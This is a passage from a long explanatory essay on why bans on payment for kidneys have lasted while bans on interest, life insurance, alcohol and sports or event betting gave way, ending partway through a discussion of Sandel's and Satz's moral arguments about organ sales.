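The imports also make it hard to judge how strong the European norm is. Because governments can import American plasma, they have not had to choose between paying donors and leaving many patients untreated. They came closer to that choice in 2020, when the pandemic cut American plasma collection by about a fifth.

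## Organs: a ban that has held despite a deadly shortage

No country exports kidneys the way the United States exports plasma, so governments that ban payment for organs have no lawful foreign supply. A patient whose kidneys fail can stay on dialysis, find a willing living donor, wait for a kidney from a deceased donor, or buy one illegally abroad. Some patients die waiting, but almost every government that banned payment has kept the ban.

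### The doctor who wanted to sell kidneys

In 1983 H. Barry Jacobs, a Virginia physician, wrote to American hospitals looking for partners in a company called International Kidney Exchange. Alvin Roth reproduces the letter in *Kidney sales proposal in 1983* (2014) and infers from its bulk-mail stamp that Jacobs sent many copies. Jacobs planned to buy kidneys from living people, most of them poor and some in developing countries, and sell them to patients who could pay.

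Jacobs was a poor advocate for the idea. Virginia had revoked his medical license after his conviction for mail fraud over Medicare billing, and he had spent ten months in jail. The New York Times covered his plan that September (reposted on a forum for living donors by Clark, 2014). David Ogden, president of the National Kidney Foundation, said a cash offer would make "a travesty of informed consent" by tempting people to accept the risks of surgery. Other specialists worried that doctors wouldn't know the sellers' medical histories and that parents would sell their children's kidneys. Jacobs replied that 70,000 Americans depended on dialysis and that volunteers had given them just over 5,000 kidneys the year before.

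The specialists also had a medical objection, which was one of the original reasons for the ban. They held that a kidney from an unrelated living donor did no better than one from a dead donor, so there was no reason to operate on a healthy stranger. The ban remains even though this is no longer true. According to the Congressional Research Service, kidneys from living donors typically last longer than those from dead donors.

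Foundation officials knew of no law that would stop Jacobs. Congress was then working on an uncontroversial bill to create a national network for sharing organs from dead donors. According to The New Republic, Jacobs testified that the government could bring people to the United States, pay each of them perhaps $1,000 for a kidney and send them home. Paul Terasaki, the president of a transplant society, told Congress that physicians strongly condemned the scheme. Congress added a ban on payment to the bill, which became the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984.

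The act doesn't define its key phrase, "valuable consideration," except by listing expenses that don't count. The Congressional Research Service found no discussion of the phrase's meaning in the legislative history. A Senate committee wrote only that nobody should profit from selling organs. This vagueness later made reformers' work easier.

### A price inherited from family donors

The economists Beard, Jackson and Kaserman argued in *The Failure of U.S. Organ Procurement Policy* (2008) that Congress wrote an old habit of not paying for organs into law. Surgeons performed the first successful kidney transplant in the United States in December 1954, between identical twins. They had no good drugs to stop the body from rejecting a new organ, so for years they could use only kidneys from close living relatives. Patients arrived with a donor who had already been persuaded by love, family pressure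 or a secret payment, so hospitals never had to think about paying donors.

Better anti-rejection drugs, especially cyclosporine in 1983, let surgeons transplant organs from dead strangers. Hospitals now had to ask grieving families to help someone they had never met, but still offered them no compensation. Beard and colleagues think nobody seriously examined whether unpaid donation would produce enough organs before Congress banned payment.

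Their account is convincing for dead donors but less so for living ones. Jacobs had raised the question of paying living donors before Congress, and members rejected the idea knowingly, if hastily. Nobody had proposed anything as alarming for the families of dead donors, yet the act banned paying them too.

Beard and colleagues attribute the ban's survival to interest groups. Dialysis clinics, organ procurement agencies and transplant centers can all gain from a shortage, while the patients are sick, scattered and disproportionately poor. Federal officials estimate that two companies hold about 74 percent of the dialysis market, according to EconoTimes' *DaVita Backs U.S. Kidney Plan, Pushes Back on Innovation Critique* (2026). But the federal government pays for most American dialysis and would save money if more patients got transplants. Countries without large private dialysis companies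 also ban payment for organs, so the companies' profits can't be the main explanation.

### From an American law to a worldwide rule

In May 1989 the World Health Organization called for a global ban on commercial organ trafficking. The Los Angeles Times' *Body Parts Needed for Transplants* reported that the West German health minister, Ursula Lehr, spoke in favor of the ban and described brokers who bought organs "for a pittance" from people in financial distress. The organization adopted guiding principles on transplants in 1991 and revised them in 2010. They call for people to donate organs freely, without payment or any other reward of monetary value, though donors may recover reasonable expenses and lost income.

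Doctors and officials from dozens of countries adopted the Istanbul Declaration in 2008. It condemns "transplant commercialism", the treatment of organs as commodities. It also distinguishes legitimate travel for a transplant from "transplant tourism", in which the patient buys the organ or treating foreigners leaves too few organs for local people.

Neither document binds governments, but several countries where foreigners had gone to buy kidneys tightened their laws. India banned organ sales in 1994 and Pakistan in 2007. In 2008 the Philippines stopped foreigners from receiving kidneys from unrelated Filipinos. By 2019, Iran was the only country that allowed payment (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, *Paying for Kidneys*, 2019).

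### What the shortage costs

In 1982 a little over 10,000 Americans were waiting for kidneys. The national list for all organs, most of whose patients need kidneys, then grew for more than twenty years:

| Year | People waiting for an organ |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 16,026 |
| 1995 | 43,937 |
| 2010 | 106,131 |
| 2026 | More than 100,000 |

More than 6,000 people died each year from 2000 to 2009 while waiting for a transplant, and over half of them needed a kidney. Representative Morgan Griffith told a U.S. Congress (2024) hearing that about 17 people were dying each day, or roughly 6,200 a year. These figures understate the loss because patients also leave the list when they become too sick for surgery. Taxpayers spend $52 billion a year on kidney failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026). More kidneys would save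 only part of that, since many dialysis patients are too ill for a transplant. Elias and colleagues cite an estimate that each kidney transplant saves $150,000 to $200,000 in medical costs.

People debating payment disagree about whether dead donors could supply enough organs. If they could, the government could pay the donors' families and would not need organs from healthy people. Beard and colleagues think the supply would be enough, because hospitals were using only about half of the potential dead donors. The New Republic, citing a 2003 study, argues that the shortage would continue even if every potential dead donor donated, because only about 1 percent of people die in circumstances that allow donation.

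Doubling the number of kidneys from dead donors would probably have come close to meeting a year's demand in the United States. American surgeons transplanted about 19,900 kidneys in 2017, some 14,000 of them from dead donors. Twice as many from dead donors would have raised the total to about 34,000, compared with an estimated demand of 38,000 a year. The tens of thousands of people already on the list would still have been waiting.

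### What a kidney might cost

Gary Becker, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Julio Elías tried to estimate the price that would end the shortage. In *Introducing Incentives in the Market for Live and Cadaveric Organ Donations* (2007), they added up what a living seller would want compensation for. They put the risk of dying in surgery at 1 in 1,000 and used $5 million as the value that people implicitly place on their lives when they accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. They then added lost earnings during recovery and the risk of a lower quality of life afterward:

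0.001 × $5,000,000 + $2,700 + $7,500 = $15,200

Becker and Elías thought a payment of $15,000 to $30,000 would clear the waiting list within a few years. They may have overestimated the donor's risk of death. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who wants an open market, puts it at about 3 in 10,000, which would reduce the payment needed to $11,700.

The last figure in the sum is the least certain, because researchers then knew little about donors' long-term health. Muzaale and colleagues later estimated in 2014 that 90 in 10,000 American donors would develop kidney failure over their lifetimes, compared with 14 in 10,000 equally healthy people who kept both kidneys. Donation raises the risk several times over, but the risk remains under 1 percent.

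Supporters of payment disagree about how far to go. In 2014 a group of academics asked the government to test benefits for donors, such as lifelong health insurance, while keeping the ban on private deals. Epstein refused to sign because he thought trials would take too long while patients died. He wanted Congress to repeal the ban and let brokers match buyers with sellers. Roth warned that such radical proposals can hurt moderate ones by reminding people what they found repugnant. Some surgeons prefer a government buyer. Hans Sollinger, a transplant surgeon, told Patient Care Online that a colleague's plan for government-run compensation was "becoming increasingly appealing" to him as an unofficial market in organs grew.

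### What happens to people who sell

The main worry about paying for organs is that the price that ends a shortage may be low because the sellers are desperate. Studies of illegal sales give this some support. Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people in the Indian city of Chennai who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier. Nearly all had sold to pay debts, and they received about $1,070 on average. Their family incomes had since fallen by a third, most were still in debt, and 79 percent would not recommend selling. VOA's *Selling Kidneys* reported that the study also found health problems among the sellers.

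In Egypt, 81 percent of sellers had spent the money within five months, according to Budiani Saberi and Golden (2018). They describe Yuri, who sold a kidney for $2,200 to the owner of an auto service center. The money helped pay for his mother's surgery and his siblings' living costs, but he couldn't work for several months and tired easily when he went back. An anthropologist writing in New Internationalist (2010) describes sellers who had chronic pain and depression, felt like half a man, and in some cases had been rejected by their communities.

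A market can also affect people who don't want to sell. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen found in the 1990s that moneylenders in parts of southern India pressed debtors harder where kidney selling was common, because they knew the debtors could still sell a kidney. A poor person there might be better off if nobody could sell one.

This is strong evidence against the illegal trade but weaker evidence against every form of payment. Brokers often cheated the sellers, who got little medical care afterward. The study by Goyal and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the fall in income might have happened anyway. An American program could pay far more, screen sellers and insure them for life. It might still attract mainly poor people, and it might discourage some unpaid donors, as Titmuss feared payment would do with blood. American law forbids the payments, so nobody can run a full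 trial in the United States.

### Which payments Americans reject

In late 2017, Elias and colleagues surveyed 2,666 American adults online about whether they would accept paying kidney donors. Respondents first read about kidney failure, donation and the shortage, and then each judged one of eight payment schemes. The schemes differed in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form (cash or a non-cash benefit such as tax credits or tuition vouchers) and the payer (a public agency or the patient).

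The respondents chose between their assigned scheme and the existing system five times. They first assumed that payment would produce no more than the current 19,000 or so kidney transplants a year. The assumed number then rose in steps to 38,000, enough to meet the whole annual demand. Their answers fell into five patterns:

| Response as the number of transplants rose | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
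| Always favored payment | 46% |
| Always opposed it | 21% |
| Moved from opposing to favoring | 18% |
| Moved from favoring to opposing | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

Of the 18 percent who came to support payment, almost two in five did so at the first increase in transplants. About one in seven did so only when payment would meet the entire demand. The people who always opposed payment would not accept it for any number of transplants. Psychologists study this kind of refusal as a response to taboo trade-offs.

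Support for payment depended most on who paid. If payment produced no extra transplants, 64 percent supported payment by a public agency and 49 percent supported payment by patients. If it met the whole demand, the figures were 77 and 63 percent. Changing the payer from the agency to the patient lowered support by about 15 percentage points. Each extra 10 points of transplants raised support by only about 2.6 points, so it would take roughly 57 points of additional transplants to offset that drop. The amount and form of the payment made little difference to support.

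Respondents disliked payment by patients mainly because they thought it unfair to other patients. The public agency would allocate kidneys by medical need, time on the list and similar rules. If patients had to pay, people could reasonably expect the rich to get kidneys first. Elias and colleagues did not fully explain how the patient-pays schemes would distribute kidneys, but confusion probably wasn't the reason for the opposition, because a follow-up survey that gave more detail found slightly less support. Many people who reject a kidney market may therefore object less to paying donors than to allocating kidneys by patients' ability to pay.

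*Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2016), an earlier survey by the same economists, found a similar gap. The median respondent would accept public payment if it increased the kidney supply by 6 percentage points, but would accept private payment only if the increase were 30 points.

These choices were hypothetical, and respondents had just read about the shortage, which probably made them more sympathetic to payment than most voters. Elias and colleagues also ran a test with real money, in which respondents could earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that wants to expand compensation for donors. Of those who always opposed payment, 21 percent agreed, compared with 43 percent of the others.

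Most of the survey's respondents supported some form of payment even with no gain in transplants, which makes it harder to explain the ban as the will of the majority. But opponents may care more. People who always opposed payment were about 50 percent more likely than others to leave a comment at the end of the survey, and 73 comments opposed payment while 32 favored it. A member of Congress who heard mainly from people with strong views could conclude that the public opposed payment.

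### Iran's legal market

Iran began paying living kidney donors in 1988, when its hospitals had almost no kidneys from deceased donors. A patients' charity introduces sellers to patients. The government pays for the operation and gives the seller a fixed sum and temporary health insurance, and the patient pays the rest. The rules exclude commercial brokers and forbid foreigners from buying Iranians' kidneys.

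Supporters of the program announced in 1999 that it had eliminated the country's kidney waiting list. Critics answered that the list included only patients whom doctors had referred for a transplant, and that many poor and rural Iranians with kidney failure were never referred. The program did greatly increase the number of transplants, and not only for the rich. Ghods and Savaj (2006) reported on 500 transplants in which 84 percent of the sellers and about half of the recipients were poor. Charities helped many of the poor recipients pay.

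The urologist Javaad Zargooshi interviewed 300 kidney sellers in the western Iranian city of Kermanshah and found that 85 percent would definitely not do it again. Sigrid Fry-Revere interviewed more than 200 Iranian donors for *The Kidney Sellers* (2014) and found that sellers fared much better in some cities than in others, so Zargooshi's results may not represent the whole country. His results still suggest that legalizing the trade does not by itself protect sellers.

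Iran is also an imperfect test of American proposals. Its patients pay part of the price, the feature that Elias and colleagues' respondents disliked most, and its sellers get much less money and follow-up care than American reformers propose. Iran has come to rely less on sellers since parliament allowed transplants from brain-dead donors in 2000. By 2016, dead donors supplied nearly half of the country's transplanted kidneys.

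### Buying a kidney illegally

Nobody knows how many people buy kidneys illegally. A common estimate, that 5 to 10 percent of the world's kidney transplants involve a sale, dates from about 2007 and rests on patchy reports. The trade was large before poorer countries began to restrict it. *Negative impact of trading in human organs on the development of transplantation* (1993) cites an estimate that more than 2,000 kidneys a year were sold in India to patients from the Middle East, East Asia and Europe. China also sold organs from executed prisoners to foreigners. It restricted transplants for foreigners in 2007 and later announced that it had stopped using prisoners' organs, though some outside researchers doubt this.

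A broker can't transplant a kidney without surgeons and a hospital, which gives the police and regulators someone to watch. But hospitals can be careless or complicit. In 2010 a South African hospital company admitted that its staff and facilities had taken part in 109 illegal transplants, mostly for Israeli patients. The brokers had recruited many of the sellers in Brazil, and five sellers were minors.

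Brokers can also deceive hospitals. Levy Izhak Rosenbaum, a broker in Brooklyn, charged Americans at least $120,000 for a kidney. He coached sellers to tell hospitals that they were donating out of friendship or family feeling, and reputable American hospitals performed the operations. When he pleaded guilty in 2011, he became the first person convicted under the 1984 act. So few convictions could mean that Americans mostly obey the ban or that the authorities seldom catch those who don't.

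Careful screening can stop an illegal transplant. In 2022 a Nigerian senator, Ike Ekweremadu, tried to get a kidney for his daughter from a young street trader he had brought to London. Doctors at the Royal Free Hospital doubted the trader's story and refused to operate, and a British court later sent Ekweremadu to prison.

Israel reduced organ purchases abroad by limiting insurance coverage. Its insurers used to reimburse patients for transplants in other countries, even when the patient had bought the organ. A 2008 law stopped them from paying for illegal transplants. Determined buyers could still go abroad, but they had to pay the whole bill themselves. The number of Israelis who went abroad for a kidney fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011.

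### Help for donors that doesn't count as payment

Most of the successful reforms in the United States have left the ban in place. The best known is kidney exchange, which Congress expressly allowed in 2007 and in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. Suppose a man with blood type A needs a kidney and his wife, who would donate, has type B, while a woman with type B needs one and her brother, who would also donate, has type A. Neither patient can use their own relative's kidney, but each can use the kidney from the other patient's relative. Larger exchanges link many pairs, and a donor who gives to a stranger can start a long chain of transplants. Economists including Roth developed the matching methods, and exchanges now provide more than 1,000 American transplants a year.

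Jacobs's company once used the name "kidney exchange". Roth suspects that some people prefer the term "paired donation" because they still find the older name repugnant.

Beard and colleagues, like Agmon, treat barter as a kind of market, and they find it strange that some opponents of payment support kidney exchange. The lawyer for the organization that runs the national waiting list argued that a kidney given in a swap is still a gift, because the benefit goes to the patient the donor wanted to help and she gets nothing for herself. The distinction is reasonable, but a mother who sold her kidney to pay for her son's surgery could use the same argument. It may matter more that a swap gives the rich no advantage, since each donor-patient pair gives one kidney and receives one.

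Hospitals often operate on both donors at the same time, so that neither can back out after the other has given up a kidney. They need this precaution because no court would force someone to honor a promise to donate.

Congress did not extend the 2007 exception to another kind of trade, in which a donor gives a kidney to a stranger on the waiting list and, in return, her relative moves up the list for a kidney from a dead donor. Such trades can harm patients with type O blood, who can use only type O kidneys. Often the donor has another blood type and her relative has type O, so the relative takes a scarce type O kidney ahead of others. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that a national program without safeguards would cause about 15 extra deaths a year among type O patients.

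Reformers have also tried to reduce donors' expenses, which The New Republic put at $5,000 on average and as much as $20,000 in some cases. A 2004 law authorized federal grants for travel and living costs, and in 2020 the government extended this help to lost wages and the care of children and elderly relatives, mainly for people with modest incomes. Beard and colleagues point out that such help only raises the price donors receive for a kidney from less than zero to zero.

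The Living Donor Protection Act would go a little further without paying anyone. It would stop life, disability and long-term-care insurers from refusing or overcharging people solely because they had donated an organ, unless donation posed a real actuarial risk. It would also confirm that workers can take job-protected medical leave to donate. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in early December 2026, according to the PKD Foundation (2026), a kidney patients' group. EconoTimes' *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill* (2026) reported that the official record did not yet list the vote on December 3. The bill still had to pass the House.

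The boldest proposal is the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House. It would give a refundable tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to anyone who donates a kidney without knowing who will receive it. Even donors who owe no tax would get the full $50,000, but people who donate to a relative or friend would get nothing. The program would cover kidneys removed from 2027 through 2036.

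The bill's design avoids much of what people dislike about kidney sales. The government pays, so a patient's wealth doesn't decide who gets the kidney. The five-year wait makes the credit less tempting to someone who needs cash right away. Of the eight schemes in Elias and colleagues' survey, the closest to the bill was $30,000 in noncash benefits from a public agency. It had the fewest committed opponents, about 10 percent.

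A $50,000 credit for a kidney is a payment by any ordinary definition, but one sentence of the bill provides that the credit "shall not be treated as valuable consideration" under the 1984 act. If Congress passed the bill, selling a kidney to a patient would still be a federal crime, but the government could pay a donor more than three times the price that Becker and Elías calculated.

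## Bans that gave way: interest, life insurance, alcohol and betting

Medieval lenders got around the ban on interest by calling the money something else, as the kidney bill would do with payments to donors, and the ban on interest eventually fell. Studying only lasting bans would not show whether such workarounds threaten a ban or help it survive. Religious conviction supported both lasting and failed bans. Dissenters drove the campaign against the slave trade, but the medieval Church also condemned interest, and Protestant churches led the campaign for Prohibition. A feature that lasting and failed bans share can't by itself explain why some lasted.

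### Interest on loans

Usury now means charging too much interest on a loan, but medieval Christians used the word for charging any interest. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied open usurers communion and Christian burial. Roth compares interest with payment for adoption, because people approved of free loans and objected only when the lender charged interest.

Merchants needed credit, so lenders disguised loans as other transactions. A lender could buy the right to a yearly income from the borrower's land. He could also hand over florins in one city and collect a different currency in another city months later, at an exchange rate that included his profit.

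The most ingenious device was the triple contract, which combined a partnership, an insurance policy and a sale of future profits, each lawful separately. Suppose an investor puts 100 florins into a merchant's business and expects a profit of 12, though he might lose everything. He gives up 4 florins of the expected profit for a guarantee that he will get his 100 back, and another 3 to receive a fixed sum instead of a share of whatever the business earns. He will collect 105 florins however the business does, as if he had lent the money at 5 percent.

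The theologian Johann Eck defended the triple contract in a public debate at Bologna in 1515, with financial support from the Fugger banking family. Pope Sixtus V condemned it in 1586, but many theologians read his decree narrowly and lenders kept using it. Some governments also stopped forbidding interest. England allowed rates of up to 10 percent in 1545, withdrew permission in 1552 and began tolerating interest again in 1571. France legalized interest in 1789. In the 1830s the Vatican told confessors not to trouble lenders who charged the legal rate.

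The workarounds may have prolonged the ban, since merchants who could already borrow had less reason to fight it. They also meant that the ban prevented very little. Roth notes that many people still interpret Islamic law as forbidding interest, and Islamic banks often use a similar workaround. The bank buys a $20,000 car and resells it to the customer for, say, $22,000 in installments, instead of lending the customer $20,000 to buy it.

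### Life insurance

Many people once saw life insurance as putting a price on a life and then betting on when it would end. France outlawed it in 1681 and did not firmly accept it until the early nineteenth century. The United States had no general ban, but many clergymen condemned life insurance and few people bought it.

In *Morals and Markets* (1979), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer described how life insurance became morally acceptable in the United States. Insurance companies recruited ministers to endorse their product and told husbands that a good man provides for his family after his death. Buying a policy came to be seen as a duty. Churches had already accepted something similar, as a Presbyterian fund in Philadelphia had been providing annuities for ministers' widows and children since 1759. In 1840 New York let a wife insure her husband's life and, within limits, protected the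 payout from his creditors. The value of American policies grew from about $5 million that year to nearly $100 million in 1850.

Economic change helped too. A farmer's widow could live off the farm, but a clerk's income ended when he died. That explains why families needed insurance, but Zelizer's account better explains why the companies preached duty instead of simply advertising a good deal.

Legislators also dealt with one well-founded fear, that a policyholder might want the insured person dead. In eighteenth-century London, gamblers bought policies on the lives of strangers, including sick celebrities. Parliament stopped this in 1774 by requiring an "insurable interest," which meant that the buyer had to stand to lose something if the insured person died. In a 1911 Supreme Court case that Roth quotes, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a policy without such an interest gives its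 holder "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end."

Holmes nevertheless ruled for a doctor who had paid $100 for the policy of a patient who needed money for surgery, and had taken over the premiums. Investors now buy policies from old or dying people, and the insurance industry lobbies against the practice. Roth points out that companies selling annuities, which pay a customer until death, profit from early deaths just as these investors do.

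### Alcohol

From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks in the United States, but not drinking them. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, clergy could obtain wine for services, and families could make wine at home from grapes shipped by California growers. Smugglers and illegal bars supplied nearly all other drinkers.

In *Sex, Drugs, and Death* (2026), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, Roth says Prohibition was repealed because it reduced drinking less than its supporters had expected and gave rise to organized crime. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking first fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years.

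Roth's reasons don't explain the timing. Americans knew about the gangsters and illegal bars well before 1928, yet that year they elected Herbert Hoover, a supporter of Prohibition, by a landslide. The Depression then made the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol much more attractive, and two organizations were ready to argue for repeal. Rich businessmen such as Pierre du Pont financed the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, partly because they hoped liquor taxes would reduce their income taxes. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, founded a women's organization, which argued that Prohibition endangered the young people it was meant to protect.

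Repeal looked impossible until shortly before it happened. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped write the Prohibition amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by December 5. They did this without new evidence that alcohol was harmless, and Roth notes that it still causes more early deaths than heroin. States could keep their own bans, and Mississippi kept its ban until 1966.

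### Sports betting

Many American states banned sports betting, partly because gamblers bribed players. Bettors often wager on whether the favorite will win by more than a set margin, called the spread. As Roth explains in The New Bazaar, gamblers could ask a player on the favored team to keep the margin below the spread, which let him cheat without making his team lose. In 1992 Congress barred states from legalizing sports betting, except Nevada and a few others that already had some form of it.

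Fans kept betting with illegal bookmakers and foreign websites. They could also legally play daily fantasy sports in many states, where customers pay to enter, pick a team of real athletes and win money if those athletes do well. The two biggest fantasy companies, DraftKings and FanDuel, later became the two biggest sports bookmakers.

New Jersey wanted sports betting to help its struggling casinos and racetracks. Its voters approved it in 2011, and the professional leagues and the National Collegiate Athletic Association sued to stop it. On May 14, 2018, the Supreme Court struck down the 1992 law because Congress may not order states to keep a practice illegal. The justices did not decide whether betting was acceptable. State legislatures quickly took advantage of the ruling, and by 2024 most states had legalized sports betting. Americans legally bet about $150 billion that year, compared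 with almost $5 billion taken by Nevada's bookmakers in 2017.

Legalization does not immediately end an illegal market. When Roth arrived at Columbia University in 1968, New York had recently started a state lottery, but an illegal numbers game near the campus was still popular. Its customers could choose their own numbers, which Roth remembers the state lottery not allowing at first. The organizers took the winning number from the last digits of a racetrack's published daily takings, so customers could see that it wasn't rigged.

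Phones now let customers bet on the next serve or free throw, which Roth says seems more addictive and gives gamblers a reason to corrupt any moment of a game. Jontay Porter, a professional basketball player, faked illness to leave a game so that people who had bet on him to score few points would win. The National Basketball Association banned him for life in 2024. Roth would not bring back a general ban, but he would require apps to let customers set loss limits in advance.

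### Bets on wars and fallen leaders

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency planned an online market in which traders would bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations and terrorist attacks. Its designers hoped the prices would reveal what the traders knew. Two senators denounced the plan on July 28, and the Pentagon canceled it the next day. Roth quotes Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader: "I can't believe that anybody would seriously propose that we trade in death."

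Companies now run such markets commercially, selling event contracts that typically pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests traders see about a 30 percent chance. In 2010 Congress authorized the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, to block event contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal acts if they were against the public interest. The commission went further in a 2011 rule that barred exchanges from listing any contracts on these subjects.

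An exchange called Kalshi weakened these limits in court. In 2023 the commission blocked its contracts on control of Congress, but a judge ruled the next year that "gaming" means playing games and so doesn't cover elections. Kalshi then expanded into sports. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, reports that trading on registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025.

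By 2026 people were also betting on whether Venezuela's president would stay in office and whether the Strait of Hormuz would close. Much of the betting on war took place on the offshore exchange run by Polymarket, Kalshi's rival. Roth says in The New Bazaar that prosecutors have charged people who used inside information to bet on Venezuela.

The commission still objects to contracts on killing. According to PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets*, it fears that someone might commit an attack to collect the payout, which is the danger Holmes saw in insuring a stranger. But its June proposal drew the line by asking what event settles the contract:

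| The contract pays if | Would the restriction cover it? |
|---|---|
| Russia hits Kyiv with missiles or drones | Yes, as war |
| Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a set date | Yes, because an assassination could settle it |
| Maduro loses office through an election, resignation, natural death or another listed nonviolent route | No |
| Oil closes above $120 a barrel | No, although war can raise the price |

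An exchange can thus offer a bet on a leader's fall if it words the contract carefully. This rewording changes more than the triple contract did, because it removes the payout for murder. The oil contract is closer to the triple contract, because someone who expects a war can still profit from it. Roth thinks a person with advance knowledge about the Strait of Hormuz could make far more money in the oil market than in a prediction market.

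The Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved a final rule on December 4, 2026, which takes effect 60 days after official publication. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the rule contains no automatic ban. The commission expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination. But it has to start a review within 10 days of a contract's listing, and trading may continue if it issues no order by the end of the review, normally 90 days. The 2011 rule required the exchange to keep such contracts off the market, whereas the commission now has to act to remove them.

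States are still fighting Kalshi over sports contracts. Kalshi argues that these are federally regulated financial products, so state gambling laws don't apply, and the commission agrees. *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026) reports that federal appeals courts had split two to one against that view by November 9. Three petitions were then before the Supreme Court, and Utah had charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies. *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) covers some of those who want the justices to hear New Jersey's case. They include the National Football League, which had earlier helped sue New Jersey to keep sports betting illegal. Many of the states now tax legal bookmakers, so they have revenue to protect as well as a moral position.

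### Changing repugnance

In 2007 Roth published a table of transactions that people find repugnant or once did. It includes interest, life insurance, alcohol, gambling and prediction markets, alongside slavery, vote selling and kidneys from living donors. People have not always become more tolerant. Governments once hired mercenaries openly, but an international protocol now denies mercenaries the right to prisoner-of-war status. Early American courts could sentence a bankrupt debtor to indentured servitude, but legislators made bankruptcy law gentler as people came to find servitude more repugnant and debt less so.

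Blanche Lincoln changed her mind about contracts on the Super Bowl. As a senator, she wrote the 2010 provision on event contracts and told the Senate that Super Bowl contracts "would be used solely for gambling." In an April 2026 letter from her policy firm, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission quotes, she said the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value" because it affects advertising, clothing sales and hotels. She still wanted to prohibit contracts on specific terrorist acts, assassinations and military operations.

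Some Americans still objected to bets on death in 2026, as they had in 2003. Eight senators asked the commission in April to ban all contracts on war, terrorism, elections and sports. But a private exchange is harder to stop than the Pentagon's market was. The Pentagon had to answer to Congress and could cancel its market in a day, while a private exchange has paying customers and lawyers, and can operate abroad.

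### What the failed bans had in common

Before most of these bans fell, people could legally get something very close to what the law forbade. Lenders earned a fixed return, drinkers got whiskey from a pharmacy, and fantasy sports players won money on athletes' performances. If such substitutes weaken a ban, lasting bans should have no legal substitutes, or only ones that leave out what people object to.

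Borrowers, drinkers and gamblers also usually got what they paid for and came back for more. Neither buyers nor sellers had much reason to call the police, although families often suffered from drinking and gambling. Lasting bans probably more often involve a cheated buyer, an injured seller or someone else with a reason to complain.

Reformers could usually offer a narrower rule against the abuse people feared most, such as a cap on interest, the insurable-interest requirement or a liquor license. A ban should be harder to replace if its supporters would reject any such compromise.

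Bankers, insurers, du Pont's association and New Jersey's casinos all stood to gain from legal trade, and governments could often borrow from it or tax it. Other bans might have lasted because they lacked such rich and organized opponents. The slave trade is hard to explain this way, because its defenders were also rich and organized, and they still lost.

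## The moral arguments for and against the bans

Parliament dealt with the worst fear about life insurance by requiring an insurable interest, so it didn't have to ban life insurance altogether. If a rule can remove everything wrong with a sale, the objection to the sale supports the rule rather than a ban. The arguments for banning the sale of people, votes, children and organs differ in how much of each argument would still apply if the government regulated the market well.

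### Poverty and consent

Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can’t Buy*, separated an objection about the seller's circumstances from one about the nature of the good. He called the objection about circumstances the argument from coercion, though many people call it exploitation:

1. A sale is legitimate only if both sides freely agree to it.
2. People who sell out of desperation do not freely agree.
3. Most people who would sell a kidney or a child are desperate.

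Therefore the law should forbid these sales.

Sandel himself does not draw this conclusion. He thinks a ban can be unwise even when the sale it forbids is wrong, because bans have moral and practical drawbacks.

A ban also does nothing about the desperation. A peasant who wanted to sell a kidney to feed his family is still hungry after the law stops him, and he has lost what he judged to be his best option. The law lets poor people take other risks for money. Ilya Somin, a law professor, pointed out in a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound that they may work as lumberjacks or play professional football, both of which he considers much more dangerous than selling a kidney.

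This objection assumes that an extra option can't hurt anyone, because people can always turn it down. The philosopher Debra Satz discusses that assumption in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?* (2019), and her earlier book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) explains how it can fail. Her main example is child labor. Suppose each family in a village has one working parent and needs $10 a day. While children work for $3, competition from them holds the adult wage at $7, so no family can afford to keep its child at home. If a ban raised the adult wage to $10, each family would still earn $10 and the children could go to school. Sending a child to work was each family's best option only because the other families did too.

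Satz thinks kidney sales could have a similar effect, and cites Indian moneylenders who pressed debtors harder where kidney sales were common. If lenders have a fixed amount to lend and prefer borrowers who could sell a kidney, people who refuse to sell will find it harder to borrow. But ordinary markets also harm bystanders through prices, as when buyers of second homes make a village too expensive for local people. Satz therefore needs a further reason why nobody should be worse off for keeping a kidney. She takes one from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who would draw a protective line around the body so that nobody may count its parts among society's resources. She endorses this only tentatively, because it leaves out patients who are dying for lack of a kidney.

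Consent can be doubtful for reasons other than poverty. In the study of kidney sellers in Chennai, 71 percent were married women. The reasons they gave most often were that their husbands earned the family's income or were ill. Satz suspects that some husbands pressed their wives to sell, but she notes that families press unpaid donors too. Such pressure is a reason to interview all donors, paid or unpaid, carefully and in private.

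### What a price does to a good

Sandel's other objection would apply even if every seller were rich and well informed. He calls it the argument from corruption:

1. Some goods call for a particular kind of regard, such as love for a child.
2. People who buy and sell a good treat it as a means to profit or use.
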